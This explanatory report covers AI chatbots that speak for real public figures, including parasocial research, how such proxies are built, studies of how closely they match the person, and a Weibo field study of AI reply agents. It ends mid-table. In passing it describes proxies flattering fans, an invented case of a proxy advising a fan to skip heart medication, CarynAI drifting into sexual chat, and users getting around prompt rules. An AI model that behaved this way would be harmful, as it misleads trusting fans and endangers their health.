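# AI Proxies of Public Figures and the Risks to the Fans Who Talk to Them

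## What an AI proxy is, and what a one-sided relationship is

An AI proxy is a conversational AI system that speaks to an audience in the name, style or voice of a real public figure, such as a singer, a streamer, a business author or a member of parliament. It may write text messages or talk aloud in a copy of the person's voice. A creator giving one minute to each of a million followers would need 16,667 hours, about eight years of full-time work. An AI proxy can hold those conversations at the same time, at any hour.

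Lenny Rachitsky is a product management podcaster with more than 1.2 million newsletter subscribers. More people want his advice than he can talk to, so he sends some of them to Lennybot, a proxy he made with a tool from the start-up Delphi. Lennybot has about 100 conversations a day, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). If each lasted five minutes, they would fill his working day. When the reporter called Lennybot with an invented plan to sell peanut brittle, a voice much like Rachitsky's asked who the customers were. She said they were children, but the bot told her that her real customers were the parents.

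Before language models, a public figure who wanted to seem available to everyone had to hire people to answer fans, and some still do. These workers, called paid chatters, pose as the public figure, and fans can't easily tell a chatter's messages from an AI proxy's.

### What counts as a proxy

An AI proxy composes a new answer to each fan's message. A scripted auto-reply is not a proxy, because it sends every fan the same text or picks a stored text when a certain keyword appears.

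Virtual influencers also fall outside the definition, because they represent no real person. Stein, Breves and Anders (2022), in *Parasocial interactions with real and virtual influencers*, describe them as artificial media personas that programmers or agencies create, often anonymously. One of the best known, Lil Miquela, had 3.1 million Instagram followers when they wrote. Somebody runs her account, but she is a fictional character.

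Stein and colleagues also tested whether it matters to viewers that there is no real person. They showed 179 people, most of them students, a three-minute Twitch recording of either a human streamer or a digitally created one. The two groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they responded to the streamer as a social partner, because two effects cancelled out. Viewers credited the digital streamer with less of a human mind and felt less similar to it, which weakened their response, but apart from that they responded to it more strongly than to the human. The recording was short and the study covered only one pair of streamers, but it suggests that an audience can feel it has company without a real person there. A proxy differs from a digital streamer in that fans already have a history with the person it represents. Someone who has followed a singer for ten years has formed a bond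 before ever talking to the singer's proxy, and what the proxy tells them affects the singer's reputation.

AI proxies overlap with companion chatbots. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI companion" for an agent with enough intelligence, autonomy and social skill to keep up a long-term relationship with its user. Most companions have an invented character, but if a company models one on a living actress and offers it to her fans, it is both a companion chatbot and a proxy.

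Proxies vary a great deal, and the differences that matter most for fans are whether the public figure agreed to the proxy, whether fans are told they are talking to an AI, and what the proxy is for.

The University of Lodz's *Celebrity Synaptic Copies* (2025) describes work by the marketing scholars Artur Modliński and Rebecca Trump, who distinguish two ways of copying a celebrity. A developer can reconstruct the celebrity from their digital traces without needing their cooperation, or the celebrity can take part and teach the system their tastes and values. The philosopher Peter Singer made his own chatbot, which answers ethical questions in his style. Digital versions of the psychologist Martin Seligman and the therapist Esther Perel also exist. The university's account adds that people sometimes have such doubles without their knowledge or consent. Developers can just as easily copy dead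 people, who cannot consent.

A disclosure label is a notice that tells the user a message comes from an AI. Lennybot's name more or less serves as one. Without a label, a fan can mistake a generated reply for the person's own words, which can be costly. Modliński and Trump cite a woman who lost €830,000 because she believed she was helping a sick Brad Pitt. She was deceived by a fraudster using deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a real person's image), not by a proxy in the sense used here, but the case suggests the harm someone could do with an unauthorised, unlabelled proxy.

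The simplest service a proxy offers is a reply. Since 2024 Meta has let Instagram creators set up an AI version of themselves that answers followers' direct messages and responses to their stories. The best evidence on how a proxy's replies affect fans comes from a large field study on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging platform. Other proxies offer advice, as Lennybot does. Some offer romance or sex. *Parasocial Relationships Online*, a bibliography, lists a report about a 23-year-old Snapchat influencer whose AI version, CarynAI, would act as a customer's girlfriend for a dollar a minute. A few do constituency work. In August 2025 the British MP Mark Sewards launched an AI version of himself to take questions from the people he represents in Leeds. Modliński imagines this going much further, with a populist leader's copy advising voters how to act and vote after the leader has left office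 or died.

An authorised, labelled advice bot and an unauthorised, unlabelled romantic one use the same technique but otherwise have little in common. We can learn little about the second from evidence about the first, so generalisations about "AI clones" can be misleading.

### Intimacy at a distance

The feelings that a proxy draws on are much older than the software. Horton and Wohl (1956) named them para-social in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*. They studied the host of the American radio or television show, whom they called the persona, a performer who appears as himself, faces the camera and chats as though to one person in private. They called the result "intimacy at a distance" in the paper's subtitle.

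Horton and Wohl described how a television host creates the illusion of a relationship with the viewer. He makes small talk that leaves room for an answer, and he treats his band and supporting cast as old friends, so that the viewer seems to have joined their circle. He may walk into the studio audience with the camera following him. The viewer fills in the missing half of the conversation by laughing at the right moment or feeling flattered or teased, and the host has planned his next line around that response. The more the performance seems to adjust to the viewer, the more readily the viewer plays along. The host also returns at the same hour each week, and he is dependable in a way that friends are not, because he and his managers stick to a formula for his character.

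Horton and Wohl wrote that the relationship between performer and viewer is "inevitably one-sided, and reciprocity between the two can only be suggested", a passage Reagle presents to students in *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*. The performer controls the relationship, and it cannot develop by mutual effort. A viewer can write to the station, but the two writers put such letters outside the interaction. A viewer who finds the experience unsatisfying can only withdraw. Horton and Wohl also thought that the audience normally knows all this.

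Their extreme case was *Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme in which a nameless woman murmured to a lone male listener as if he were her lover. According to the special collections department at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, more than 50 further stations picked up the show, and its performer, Jean King, adapted her scripts to each market. She wore a mask at public appearances, and she sold beer and tobacco to her mostly male audience. So by about 1950, a performer had already tried using personalised intimacy at scale to sell products. However, King could not hear her listeners or tailor her scripts to each one.

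Groszman (2020), in *Revisiting parasocial theory in fan studies*, finds that Horton and Wohl thought one-sided bonds complement a normal social life for the great majority of people. Although they are sometimes remembered as having called fans sick, they saw pathology only when the bond replaces all of a person's real relationships, or when it proceeds "in absolute defiance of objective reality", meaning that the fan believes the relationship is mutual and expects the star to return it. Groszman admits that another passage complicates this reading, since Horton and Wohl also called the experience compensatory for isolated people. Horton and Wohl based their essay on watching programmes and thinking about them, and they did not measure any audience.

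### Interaction and relationship

Later researchers distinguished parasocial interactions from parasocial relationships. A parasocial interaction is the feeling, during exposure, of a give-and-take with a media figure who cannot respond. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond that lasts between exposures. A viewer who answers a newsreader's "good evening" is having a parasocial interaction. If the same viewer misses the newsreader during the holidays and trusts her more than a stranger, that is a parasocial relationship. Either can occur without the other. For example, a fan can feel devoted to a footballer who has never looked into a camera, and Groszman points out that such a fan need not be under any illusion.

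For decades the standard questionnaire blurred parasocial interaction with parasocial relationships. Rubin, Perse and Powell (1985), in *Loneliness, Parasocial Interaction, and Local Television News Viewing*, built a 20-item parasocial interaction scale for viewers of local news, and a ten-item version followed in 1987. Despite its name, the scale mostly covers feelings that last between programmes, such as missing the person or wanting to meet them. In 2011 Tilo Hartmann and Charlotte Goldhoorn published a six-item alternative, the experience of parasocial interaction scale, which covers only what a viewer feels while watching. Jayson Dibble, Hartmann and Sarah Rosaen argued in 2016 that the older scale measures relationships and that the newer one is the better measure of interaction.

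Möri, Mangold and Fahr (2026) show the difference clearly in *Enriching research of parasocial experiences through better measurement of parasocial processing (PSP)*. They asked two samples of 500 American adults to recall a media character and then rate statements from 1 ("do not agree at all") to 5 ("agree completely").

| Scale | Sample statements, paraphrased | Mean score in the two samples |
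|---|---|---|
| Rubin scale, ten items | The character makes me feel comfortable, as a friend would. I miss the character when I don't watch for a while. | 3.23 and 3.24 |
| Parasocial relationships scale | I could trust the character completely. I could count on the character in times of need. | 3.03 and 3.00 |
| Experience of parasocial interaction scale, six items | While watching, I felt the character knew I was there. I felt the character reacted to what I said or did. | 1.42 and 1.53 |

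People readily agreed that a character felt like a friend, but hardly anyone agreed that the character knew they were there. In the same study, Möri and colleagues also measured emotional involvement, meaning how far people shared a character's emotions and felt compassion for the character. In the first of the two samples, emotional involvement correlated at 0.86 with both the Rubin scale and the relationship scale, where 1 would be a perfect match, but at only 0.31 with the experience scale. This, too, is about what one would expect if the Rubin scale measures a relationship under another name.

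The average scores do not show how attached people are to their favourites, because Möri and colleagues asked some respondents to think of a character they disliked or had barely engaged with. Their questions also suit characters in shows, who seldom address the viewer. A streamer who reads out viewers' names would probably score higher on the experience scale.

Because of the confusion over scales, a study that reports an effect on "parasocial interaction" but used the Rubin scale very likely found something about the lasting bond. This applies to dozens of studies.

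### What the bonds do for ordinary audiences

Most people seem to form such bonds to some degree. Respondents in both of Möri and colleagues' samples averaged above the midpoint of the Rubin scale, even with disliked characters included. The samples roughly matched the US adult population, though they were whiter and had too few people over 75.

Loneliness does not seem to lead in any simple way to stronger parasocial relationships. Rubin and colleagues looked for a link in 1985, using questionnaires from 329 people. Lonelier respondents talked less with other people, but they did not consistently have a stronger tie to a newsreader. *Correlates of Parasocial Interactions*, a University of Vermont paper, interprets the link as depending on how much a person relies on television. Groszman quotes Hartmann's 2016 review, which found no simple and direct link between a person's social deficits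 and the strength of their parasocial relationships. Social skill helps people form these relationships, apparently because the relationships develop much as ordinary friendships do. Some people who want closeness but feel anxious about being vulnerable are especially drawn to parasocial relationships, but studies of that group did not find that they used media figures to avoid real relationships.

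Stein et al., in *Feeling better*, offer a reason why the loneliness studies had such mixed results. They found that parasocial ties were associated with a person's immediate social needs, not with loneliness in general. Someone with plenty of friends may still want to hear a familiar voice on a bad evening, and researchers who treat loneliness as a fixed trait will miss this.

The bonds help up to a point. Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Kurt Hugenberg reported in 2009 that turning to a favourite television programme lowered people's feelings of loneliness. Yet viewers seem to regard the figures as something like quasi-friends, a term the Vermont paper borrows from 1985, and a quasi-friend may not make up for having no friends. A lonely person could turn to a television host for company, enjoy the programme and remain lonely. Groszman adds a benefit that comes from other fans, since people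 who like the same band have something to talk about. She and a friend grew closer once they both liked EXO, a Korean boy group. That benefit could easily disappear when each fan talks privately with the star's double, though nobody has shown that it does.

Celebrity worship is a darker, more extreme pattern, which *Defining parasocial relationship experiences* (Giles, 2023) distinguishes from both parasocial relationships and fandom. Psychologists usually measure it with the Celebrity Attitude Scale, which Lynn McCutcheon, Rense Lange and James Houran published in 2002. At the mild end, respondents agree that they enjoy talking about the celebrity with friends. Further up, they agree that the celebrity is their soulmate, and at the extreme that they would probably break the law if the celebrity asked. Only a minority get past the mild items. John Maltby and colleagues reported in 2004 that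 people who scored high on the intense, personal items also had poorer mental health, and that a tendency to anxiety and a habit of coping by withdrawal accounted for much of the link.

That last detail leaves open what causes what. Intense devotion might make people unhappy, unhappy people might become intensely devoted, or an anxious temperament might produce both. The celebrity-worship findings, the 1985 results on loneliness and the associations between the scales above are all correlations. Almost two thirds of studies in the field are surveys, and fewer than one in five is an experiment. Samples lean young and female. The 2009 work on favourite programmes is stronger than most because it included experiments, but it concerned brief effects on mood, so we can learn little from it about attachments that last for years. We know less than the volume of research suggests about how these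 bonds affect people over time, and even less about what happens when they end, which researchers study as parasocial break-up.

### A figure who answers

Everything so far assumes that the figure cannot hear the fan. Schramm's *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* makes this the core of the definition, in which the persona's actions can reach the user but the user's actions cannot reach the persona.

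Even before AI proxies, some scholars asked whether the word "parasocial" still fit contact with influencers on social media, where a follower can comment under a video and now and then get a reply. Stein and colleagues would keep the word. Most messages go unread among thousands of others, so writing to an influencer resembles sending a fan letter, even if the bond may be slightly stronger than with a television star. A chapter by Hartmann in *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences* (2023) takes up what he calls the interactivity problem. The case for keeping the word holds as long as replies are rare, but an AI proxy answers every message.

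The difference, according to Hwang and colleagues, is that AI agents can "talk back". In their survey of 303 people who use AI companions, parasocial experience was among the factors most strongly associated with the companion's psychological impact, along with how much agency users saw in the companion and how engaged they were. This too is a correlation, and most of these companions presumably weren't modeled on real people, but it does suggest that the parasocial concept still describes something real when the partner is a machine.

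The scales fare worse with proxies. A television viewer who strongly agrees that the character "reacted to what I said or did" is describing an illusion, but a fan who agrees with the same statement about a proxy is correct, at least about the software. The singer or streamer has not reacted and does not know the fan exists. The fan therefore has a two-way exchange with a program and a one-way bond with a person, both under the same name, and a questionnaire that mentions only the name cannot separate them. Proxies also complicate Horton and Wohl's second warning sign. Horton and Wohl could treat a fan who expected the star to reciprocate as out of touch with reality because the evidence against it was overwhelming, but a proxy gives that fan new evidence of reciprocity in every conversation.

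Fans may not accept a proxy as a substitute. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School and has limited office hours, offered his AI double for student meetings. He told *The Straits Times* that it went badly: "They actually want to meet me." But Shipley's students could hope to meet him if they turned down the double. Most fans of a famous singer will never meet the singer, so they must choose between the proxy and no reply at all. The theory of one-sided relationships was developed around figures who could not answer, which leaves open what changes when a proxy answers in their name.

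## How a proxy is built, and how closely it matches the person

A proxy's reply draws on several components, and only some of them contain anything the public figure has said or written. In an invented example, a fitness creator posts interval workouts with heart-rate targets, and a company runs a proxy that answers her fans by text and voice. The creator has never mentioned beta blockers, which are common heart medicines that slow the pulse. A fan writes to the proxy that her doctor has put her on beta blockers and she can no longer reach the targets, and asks whether she can skip the tablet on training days.

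### One message through the system

For each reply, the system gives a language model a long prompt containing standing instructions, some passages by the creator, notes on the fan and the conversation so far.

| Component | What goes in | What comes out | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | The prompt | A draft reply | The operator chooses it; its developer trained it |
| Persona instructions | Facts about the creator, her tone, topics to avoid | A standing text in every prompt | The creator, within the operator's options |
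| Retrieval | The fan's message and an archive of posts and interviews | The passages closest in meaning to the message | The creator supplies the archive; the operator sets up the search |
| Fine-tuning (optional) | Many examples of the creator's writing | An altered language model | The operator, before any fan writes |
| Memory of the fan | Earlier chats with this fan | A few notes for the prompt | The operator |
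| Safety filter | The fan's message, the draft reply or both | The draft, a stock reply or a warning flag | The operator, sometimes with rules from the creator |
| Voice cloning (optional) | The final text and a recording of the creator | Speech in a copy of her voice | The operator, using a recording of her |

A proxy relies mostly on a general language model, which its developer has trained on an enormous amount of text and then trained further to behave as a helpful assistant. Meta (2024) built AI Studio, the tool behind its Instagram creators' proxies, on its own Llama 3.1 model. Creators could choose which of their Instagram content the AI used, topics to avoid, links to share and which followers got replies. In August 2026 Meta stopped people from creating or editing AI characters in AI Studio, but it kept existing characters running and began moving them to newer models. A proxy's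 manner could therefore change after its creator can no longer adjust it. But *Meta updates creator assistant chatbot* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's creator assistant can now answer viewers' questions under posts in the creator's voice.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail a complete system that imitated the paper's lead author, using ten years of his private messages. Each prompt contained about 31,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Instructions took up 1,500 of them, his personality-test scores 400, a description of his writing habits 600 and a short autobiography 3,300. Nearly all the rest, about 25,000, consisted of old messages that the system selected for that reply.

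The system picks passages by retrieval. The operator cuts the archive into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the fan's message in the same way and looks up the nearest passages. Wellyanto and colleagues' system fetched the 50 nearest each time. According to Prifina's *How Responses Work*, that company's proxies use the passages only for the current reply and never retrain the model on them. The nearest passages are not always relevant. The fitness creator's archive holds nothing on beta blockers, so the search might return a video about heart-rate targets and a post telling followers to skip their caffeine pill before evening workouts.

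In fine-tuning, the operator instead continues the model's training on the creator's own words, which changes the model itself. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a volunteer's private messages, which also went back about ten years. Combining the methods worked best. Used separately, fine-tuning was better at the volunteer's style in everyday chat, and retrieval was better at opinions and preferences. Asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short reply in the right tone, naming mysteries and science fiction. The model with retrieval named *The Lord of the Rings*, but in wording that sounded less like the volunteer.

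Fine-tuning can also make a proxy worse. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) reports that fine-tuned imitations repeated whole sentences in about 70% of calls, compared with 6% for the model without fine-tuning. The real speakers never did.

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so operators who want continuity store notes. If a fan mentioned a half marathon last month, the system can add that to the prompt, and the reply may open by asking how her training is going, even though the creator has never heard of the race. A proxy also needs an up-to-date record of the creator, who may have changed her mind about a diet or a training method. *CloneMem* (2026) tests whether systems can follow a person's experiences and opinions through diaries, posts and messages, and finds that existing memory systems do this poorly. In Guo and colleagues' study, the imitation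 improved as they added older messages, up to about eight years' worth, and then got slightly worse.

Operators can check the fan's message, the draft reply or both. In a simple version described in Syracuse University's *mentorAI Settings & Options*, the owner of a teaching bot describes the messages that the system should flag. Science News Explores' *Want your own AI double?* reports that Delphi, the company behind Lennybot, has a "strictness" setting that limits a proxy to topics in its training material. A creator can also preset a reply for questions she would rather not answer. The article's source for the preset replies is a digital clone of Delphi's co-founder, Dara Ladjevardian.

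Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, doubts that such settings can fully control a model whose output is unpredictable by design. CarynAI, the paid girlfriend bot, went along with sexual conversations that its creator did not intend. Wellyanto and colleagues argue that users find ways around limits written into a prompt, so operators need separate programs to block forbidden actions.

If the fan has chosen voice, a speech model reads out the text. A single recording can be enough to copy someone's voice, as it was for the public figures in *VIPBench* (2026), a test of how people perceive cloned voices. The copy may not satisfy a fan who knows the original, though. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) describes an experiment with an animated character in which listeners often recognised a familiar person's voice but dwelt on how it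 differed from the original.

A system can also imitate the timing of a person's replies. Wellyanto and colleagues made theirs wait at least ten seconds and then simulate typing at 40 words a minute, so a reply took about 25 seconds, close to the human players' median of 26.

### Where the answer about the tablet could come from

The model could answer from its general training, which included a lot of medical writing. It might tell the fan to keep taking her beta blockers, ask her doctor about exercise and judge effort by her breathing instead of her pulse. This would be good advice, since stopping beta blockers suddenly can be dangerous, but none of it would come from the creator.

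The proxy could also adapt the creator's caffeine post and tell the fan to skip the tablet when she trains. The advice would come from the creator, but she was talking about caffeine. This would be the worst outcome, and the proxy could produce it while staying close to the creator's material.

The fan's wording also affects the answer, and her question already favours skipping the tablet. If the proxy's answer is hesitant and she replies that the creator always tells people to listen to their bodies, her version of the creator's views becomes part of the prompt for the next answer, and the model may treat it as a fact about the creator.

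Finally, the filter could recognise a medical question and send a stock reply, depending on the settings. Coachvox's *FAQs*, a help page from another company that sells such proxies, states that by default a proxy uses both the owner's material and the model's wider knowledge. Owners can switch on "only my content", but Coachvox advises leaving it off most of the time. With it on, the fan would probably not get the general medical advice, but the caffeine post would still be in the archive.

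A proxy can give any answer in the creator's voice, with her usual greeting and favourite phrases. The persona instructions and examples of her writing shape the wording of every reply, wherever its content came from. A fan can't tell from how a reply sounds whether it reflects the creator's beliefs or something the model supplied, and the familiar style gives the fan a reason to trust both equally.

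### Why the match is only an estimate

Posts and interviews record how someone performs for a crowd. A proxy built from broadcasts will learn the formula that Horton and Wohl saw in television hosts. The fitness creator's videos show how she encourages thousands of people at once, but they contain little evidence of how she would talk to one worried person in private, or whether she would decline to answer. Wellyanto and colleagues could use private messages because the subject was one of the researchers. Operators working from public material have much less evidence of how the person talks in private.

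The general model fills any remaining gaps, usually with something typical. In *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025), a participant asked a friend's clone to name the worst film the friend had ever seen. It named *The Room*, a popular answer online, but the participant knew that the friend had never watched it. Someone who knew the friend less well would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

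Training also pulls models towards agreement, because developers reward answers that people rate highly and people tend to like being agreed with. One of the lead author's friends noticed this in Wellyanto and colleagues' study when he called the other player incompetent and got no response, whereas the real man "would've pushed back". The researchers point out that their own instructions to stay on topic may have discouraged disagreement. People who chatted with the clones in Liu and colleagues' study also found them too enthusiastic or friendly, and one compared it to being "catfished", or deceived by a fake online identity.

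Fans may like a public figure for her bluntness, which may also protect them when they ask about medicine. A proxy that copies her jokes but not her willingness to say no is a poor substitute for her when a fan asks for permission to do something unwise.

### How close the match is

Wellyanto and colleagues tested their system, which imitates the lead author, with a game. One of his friends chatted with two hidden players and had to decide which one was him. The judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds against another friend pretending to be him, and in 7 of 20 rounds against the man himself. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and both concern one person and an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges' comments are more informative than the scores. They noted that the system overdid his style, repeating the same opening and using too many emojis. It also ignored a mention of New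 Orleans, where he and one judge had been to a bachelor party.

How good an imitation seems depends on who is judging. Guo and colleagues asked seven acquaintances of their volunteer to rank real and generated answers by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. The acquaintances put the real answers first most often. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, preferred one of the imitations to the real answers. Fans of a public figure fall between the two groups. They know her catchphrases as well as a friend would, so they may notice a clumsy imitation, but they are closer to strangers on private matters and unfamiliar topics.

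The largest test of fidelity used surveys instead of chat. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies on topics such as politics, privacy and hiring, with 1,784 people and 164 outcomes. The researchers made a "digital twin" of each person by giving the language model GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then had the person and the twin answer the same new questions. They scored accuracy by how close the two answers were, so a twin one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. They also measured the correlation between twins' and people's answers, which shows whether people who scored higher also had twins that scored higher.

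| What the language model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy barely improved when hundreds of a person's answers about their character and preferences were added to their age, income, politics and a few similar facts. The answers helped somewhat in telling people apart, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. Some of the shortfall is because people are hard to predict. Even a conventional statistical model trained on up to 650 people's actual answers to the same question had a correlation below 0.29.

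Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distorted the people they stood for. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the bare model's answers than to those of the people they represented. The second is stereotyping, as the twins' answers resembled what the model produced from demographic facts alone. The third is representation bias, as the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The fourth is ideological bias, as the twins expressed more trust in other people and more acceptance of technology, such as hiring by algorithm, than the real respondents did. The fifth is hyper-rationality, as the twins were too well informed and too logical, with perfect scores on factual questions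 that people often got wrong.

These twins were of ordinary people, and the tests used survey questions, not conversation. A famous singer's proxy may do better, because the general model was probably trained on thousands of pages about her, though those pages mostly describe her public character. A creator with 50,000 followers may barely appear in the model's training data, so the results on ordinary people are a better guide for her. The pull towards the average is a problem for any public figure's proxy, since fans usually follow someone for how she differs from the average.

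### Drift over a long conversation

A proxy that starts out close to the person may gradually stop speaking or behaving as the person would. This is called persona drift, and it can begin within a single conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The simulated student wrote 14 messages in each of 1,200 conversations. Four language models rated how strongly the symptoms came through, on a scale from 0 to 54. With no correction, the average rating fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 at the end.

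The researchers tried several remedies, none of which stopped the later decline. Repeating the full persona description during the conversation slowed it by 35–38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22–27%. Having a second model compare the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and write a specific correction slowed it by 87%.

There are two likely causes. As the conversation grows, the original instructions become a smaller share of the text the model processes, and earlier research suggests that they lose influence. The model's tendency to give agreeable, socially expected replies may then return it to its ordinary manner. If so, the proxy of a sarcastic comedian would become more polite as the conversation continued. Leins and colleagues did not test these causes, and their student had no source material to retrieve. Adding fresh passages of a creator's writing to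 each prompt may work somewhat like a reminder, though probably more of the creator's style than of their character.

How well a model stays in character also depends on the topic of conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity over conversations of up to 15 turns, without giving them a public figure to play. The models kept to their usual assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it when a simulated user worked through emotional problems or discussed AI self-awareness. Fans who confide in a proxy are having the kind of conversation in which these models were least stable.

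A proxy can lose its persona suddenly. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an AI agent that lost its system-level instructions but still had access to earlier conversation in its persona, "Paul". After an ordinary greeting, it began to treat Paul as somebody else. A singer's proxy that failed this way would talk to fans about the singer in the third person. Shortening the record of a long chat is not a reliable way for operators to restore the persona, according to *ContextEcho* (2026), which measured drift in 23 models during long coding sessions.

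### What people expect clones to do to reputation and relationships

Liu and colleagues interviewed 32 social media users, mostly young adults, about how they would feel if a clone represented them or if they had to deal with one. The interviews used a workbook of eight imagined uses, such as a clone that chats with visitors to a profile or declines invitations. Fourteen participants took the role of the person represented. Six of them then each supplied 100 messages for a GPT-4 chatbot and recruited three friends or followers, who talked to it for five minutes. The participants were not celebrities, and most of the findings are participants' predictions about their own behaviour.

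The people represented by clones liked the idea of keeping up with friends without much effort, but several of their contacts resented it. These contacts would feel undervalued if the other person had stopped making an effort, even if they heard from the clone more often. Participants also worried that generated posts would make everyone on a platform seem less genuine, including people who didn't use clones. One feared that a clone full of personal information could encourage "stalker tendencies".

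The people represented expected their clones to influence them. Some thought they might copy a clone's better habits, and some felt they would have to behave like it to appear consistent. A creator whose proxy is warmer than she is could feel the same pressure to match it when she meets fans.

Several participants expected a clone to shape their opinion of a person more if they didn't already know that person well. Most fans, unlike close friends, can't compare the clone with the original. Participants said that if their own clone behaved badly, they would take responsibility, contact the other person and apologise. People on the receiving end were less inclined to raise a problem, especially with a stranger's clone, and would let small errors pass. A creator who is willing to apologise for her proxy may therefore never hear from the fans it misled.

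## What a reply does to a fan's attachment

Most comments under a famous person's post go unanswered. Regular commenters know this and write anyway, partly for the other fans and partly in the hope that the person will notice. A reply from the person's account will probably strengthen a fan's attachment.

A reply seems to prove that the influencer noticed the fan. Horton and Wohl's television host could only hint that he had noticed the viewer, who had to imagine the rest. Someone with a million followers can't read every comment, so a fan who gets a reply may infer that the influencer picked theirs out. When a proxy replies, that inference is wrong, because software picked the comment and the influencer may never see it. But the reply appears in the same place and under the same name as one the influencer wrote.

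A reply can also respond to something a particular fan has said, which a broadcast cannot do. Levitt (2026), in *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience*, describes an exchange on Weibo in which an influencer had posted about an obsession with a mixed carrot juice. A follower wrote that they liked the tomato flavour, and the influencer's AI agent agreed that tomato was great and suggested trying something different next time. If the software also keeps notes, later replies can refer to earlier ones. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, treats this memory as a separate factor because it gives the relationship "a shared past".

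Finally, people tend to feel that they should respond to a friendly remark, and the agent's "next time" gives them an opening to do so. Hwang and colleagues expect people to be more likely to treat an AI agent as a social partner when it can respond, and more so when it uses warm language and seems empathetic.

The first of these reasons depends on whom fans credit for the reply. A singer's attention is valuable because she has little of it to give, whereas a program can attend to everybody. If fans credit a reply entirely to the software, it should do little to strengthen their attachment to her.

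### Whether the bond is still parasocial

Researchers disagree about whether to call a bond parasocial once the other party answers. Hwang and colleagues keep the word. They point out that people have long formed meaningful attachments to figures who could not return them, and now form them with AI agents while knowing that no human is there. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), on intimate roleplay with chatbot characters, takes a similar view. Its chatbots adapted to what users wrote, which can create "an illusion of reciprocity" and may make the bond more potent than the traditional kind. On this account, a reply makes the old illusion more convincing, but the relationship remains one-sided because the chatbot has nothing at stake.

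*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* reports that some earlier researchers describe AI companionship as a new form of artificial intimacy, because the user's partner is an interactive technical system and not a human. The paper infers from its own results that bonds with companion chatbots are a "distinctive relationship-like form", which combines direct response, remembered conversation and an identity the user can configure.

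Researchers developed both views mainly for chatbots with invented characters. A fan who talks to a proxy interacts with software but also has a one-way bond with a real person, and the practical question is which of these relationships a reply strengthens. If fans take a reply as a sign of the singer's presence, it should affect devoted fans most and lose its effect when she appears in person. If fans simply enjoy a responsive program, neither their devotion nor her appearance should make much difference. Researchers can check these predictions with data from Weibo.

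### Weibo's reply agent

In 2024 Weibo, which had 260 million daily users, offered its top influencers an AI agent that uses the influencer's own account to answer comments. *When Influencers Delegate Replies* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how followers reacted after 225 influencers switched the agent on in July and August 2024.

Every reply carried an "AI Agent" tag next to the influencer's name. Influencers could choose whether to use the agent, but not which comments it answered, when it answered or what it wrote, and they saw a reply only after it had appeared. The agent ran on Weibo's own language model, VibeThinker, which the company had trained on popular Weibo comments and which learned each influencer's style from past posts. It answered about 5% of comments, according to Levitt, and took about 48 minutes on average to reply.

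The researchers estimated the effect of a reply with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in activity among fans who got a reply with the change among fans who didn't. This accounts for the possibility that fans would have become more active anyway, and that the two groups differed from the start. Suppose that fans who got a reply went from commenting on 0.25 posts a day to 0.40, while fans who had commented under the same post without getting a reply went from 0.25 to 0.30. The estimated effect of the reply is the difference between the two increases, 0.10 posts a day.

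The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reply. Nobody can observe that directly, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups' commenting trends in the 17 days before the reply. They also repeated the analysis on matched samples. In the stricter version, coarsened exact matching (CEM), they paired each fan who got a reply with a similar fan who didn't, based on follower count, past activity, gender, loyalty to the influencer, and the length and timing of the comment. A second method, which paired fans by their estimated chance of getting a reply, left a noticeable gap between the groups in how soon after the post they had commented, so the CEM results are probably more reliable.

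Fans who got an AI reply then commented on about 0.107 more of the influencer's posts a day, an increase of more than a third over the sample average of 0.29. The estimate was larger in the CEM sample, at 0.163. The effect lasted around two weeks and then gradually faded. In total, one reply brought the influencer roughly one or two extra comments from that fan. Zhang and colleagues also report that fans who got a reply reposted more and commented more on both sponsored and ordinary posts. Influencers posted more often after they adopted the agent, but this doesn't explain the result, because fans in the comparison group had the same extra posts to comment on.

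Human raters read 300 of the replies and judged that 117 were generic or did not address the comment. In one of the researchers' examples of a low-relevance reply, a follower asks what is in a gift pack and the reply only wishes them extra luck. Replies had more effect when they were relevant, sounded like the influencer and came promptly. Yang Gao, one of the researchers, told Levitt that an answer within a second would be too fast, because it would obviously be from a machine. The team did not have enough data to work out the best delay. Every reply was already tagged as automatic, so Gao's remark suggests that a fan can know this and still respond to signs of a person.

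### Who responded most

The effect varied a good deal with the fan and the influencer. The estimates below come from the CEM sample.

| What the researchers compared | Larger effect (extra posts commented on per day) | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
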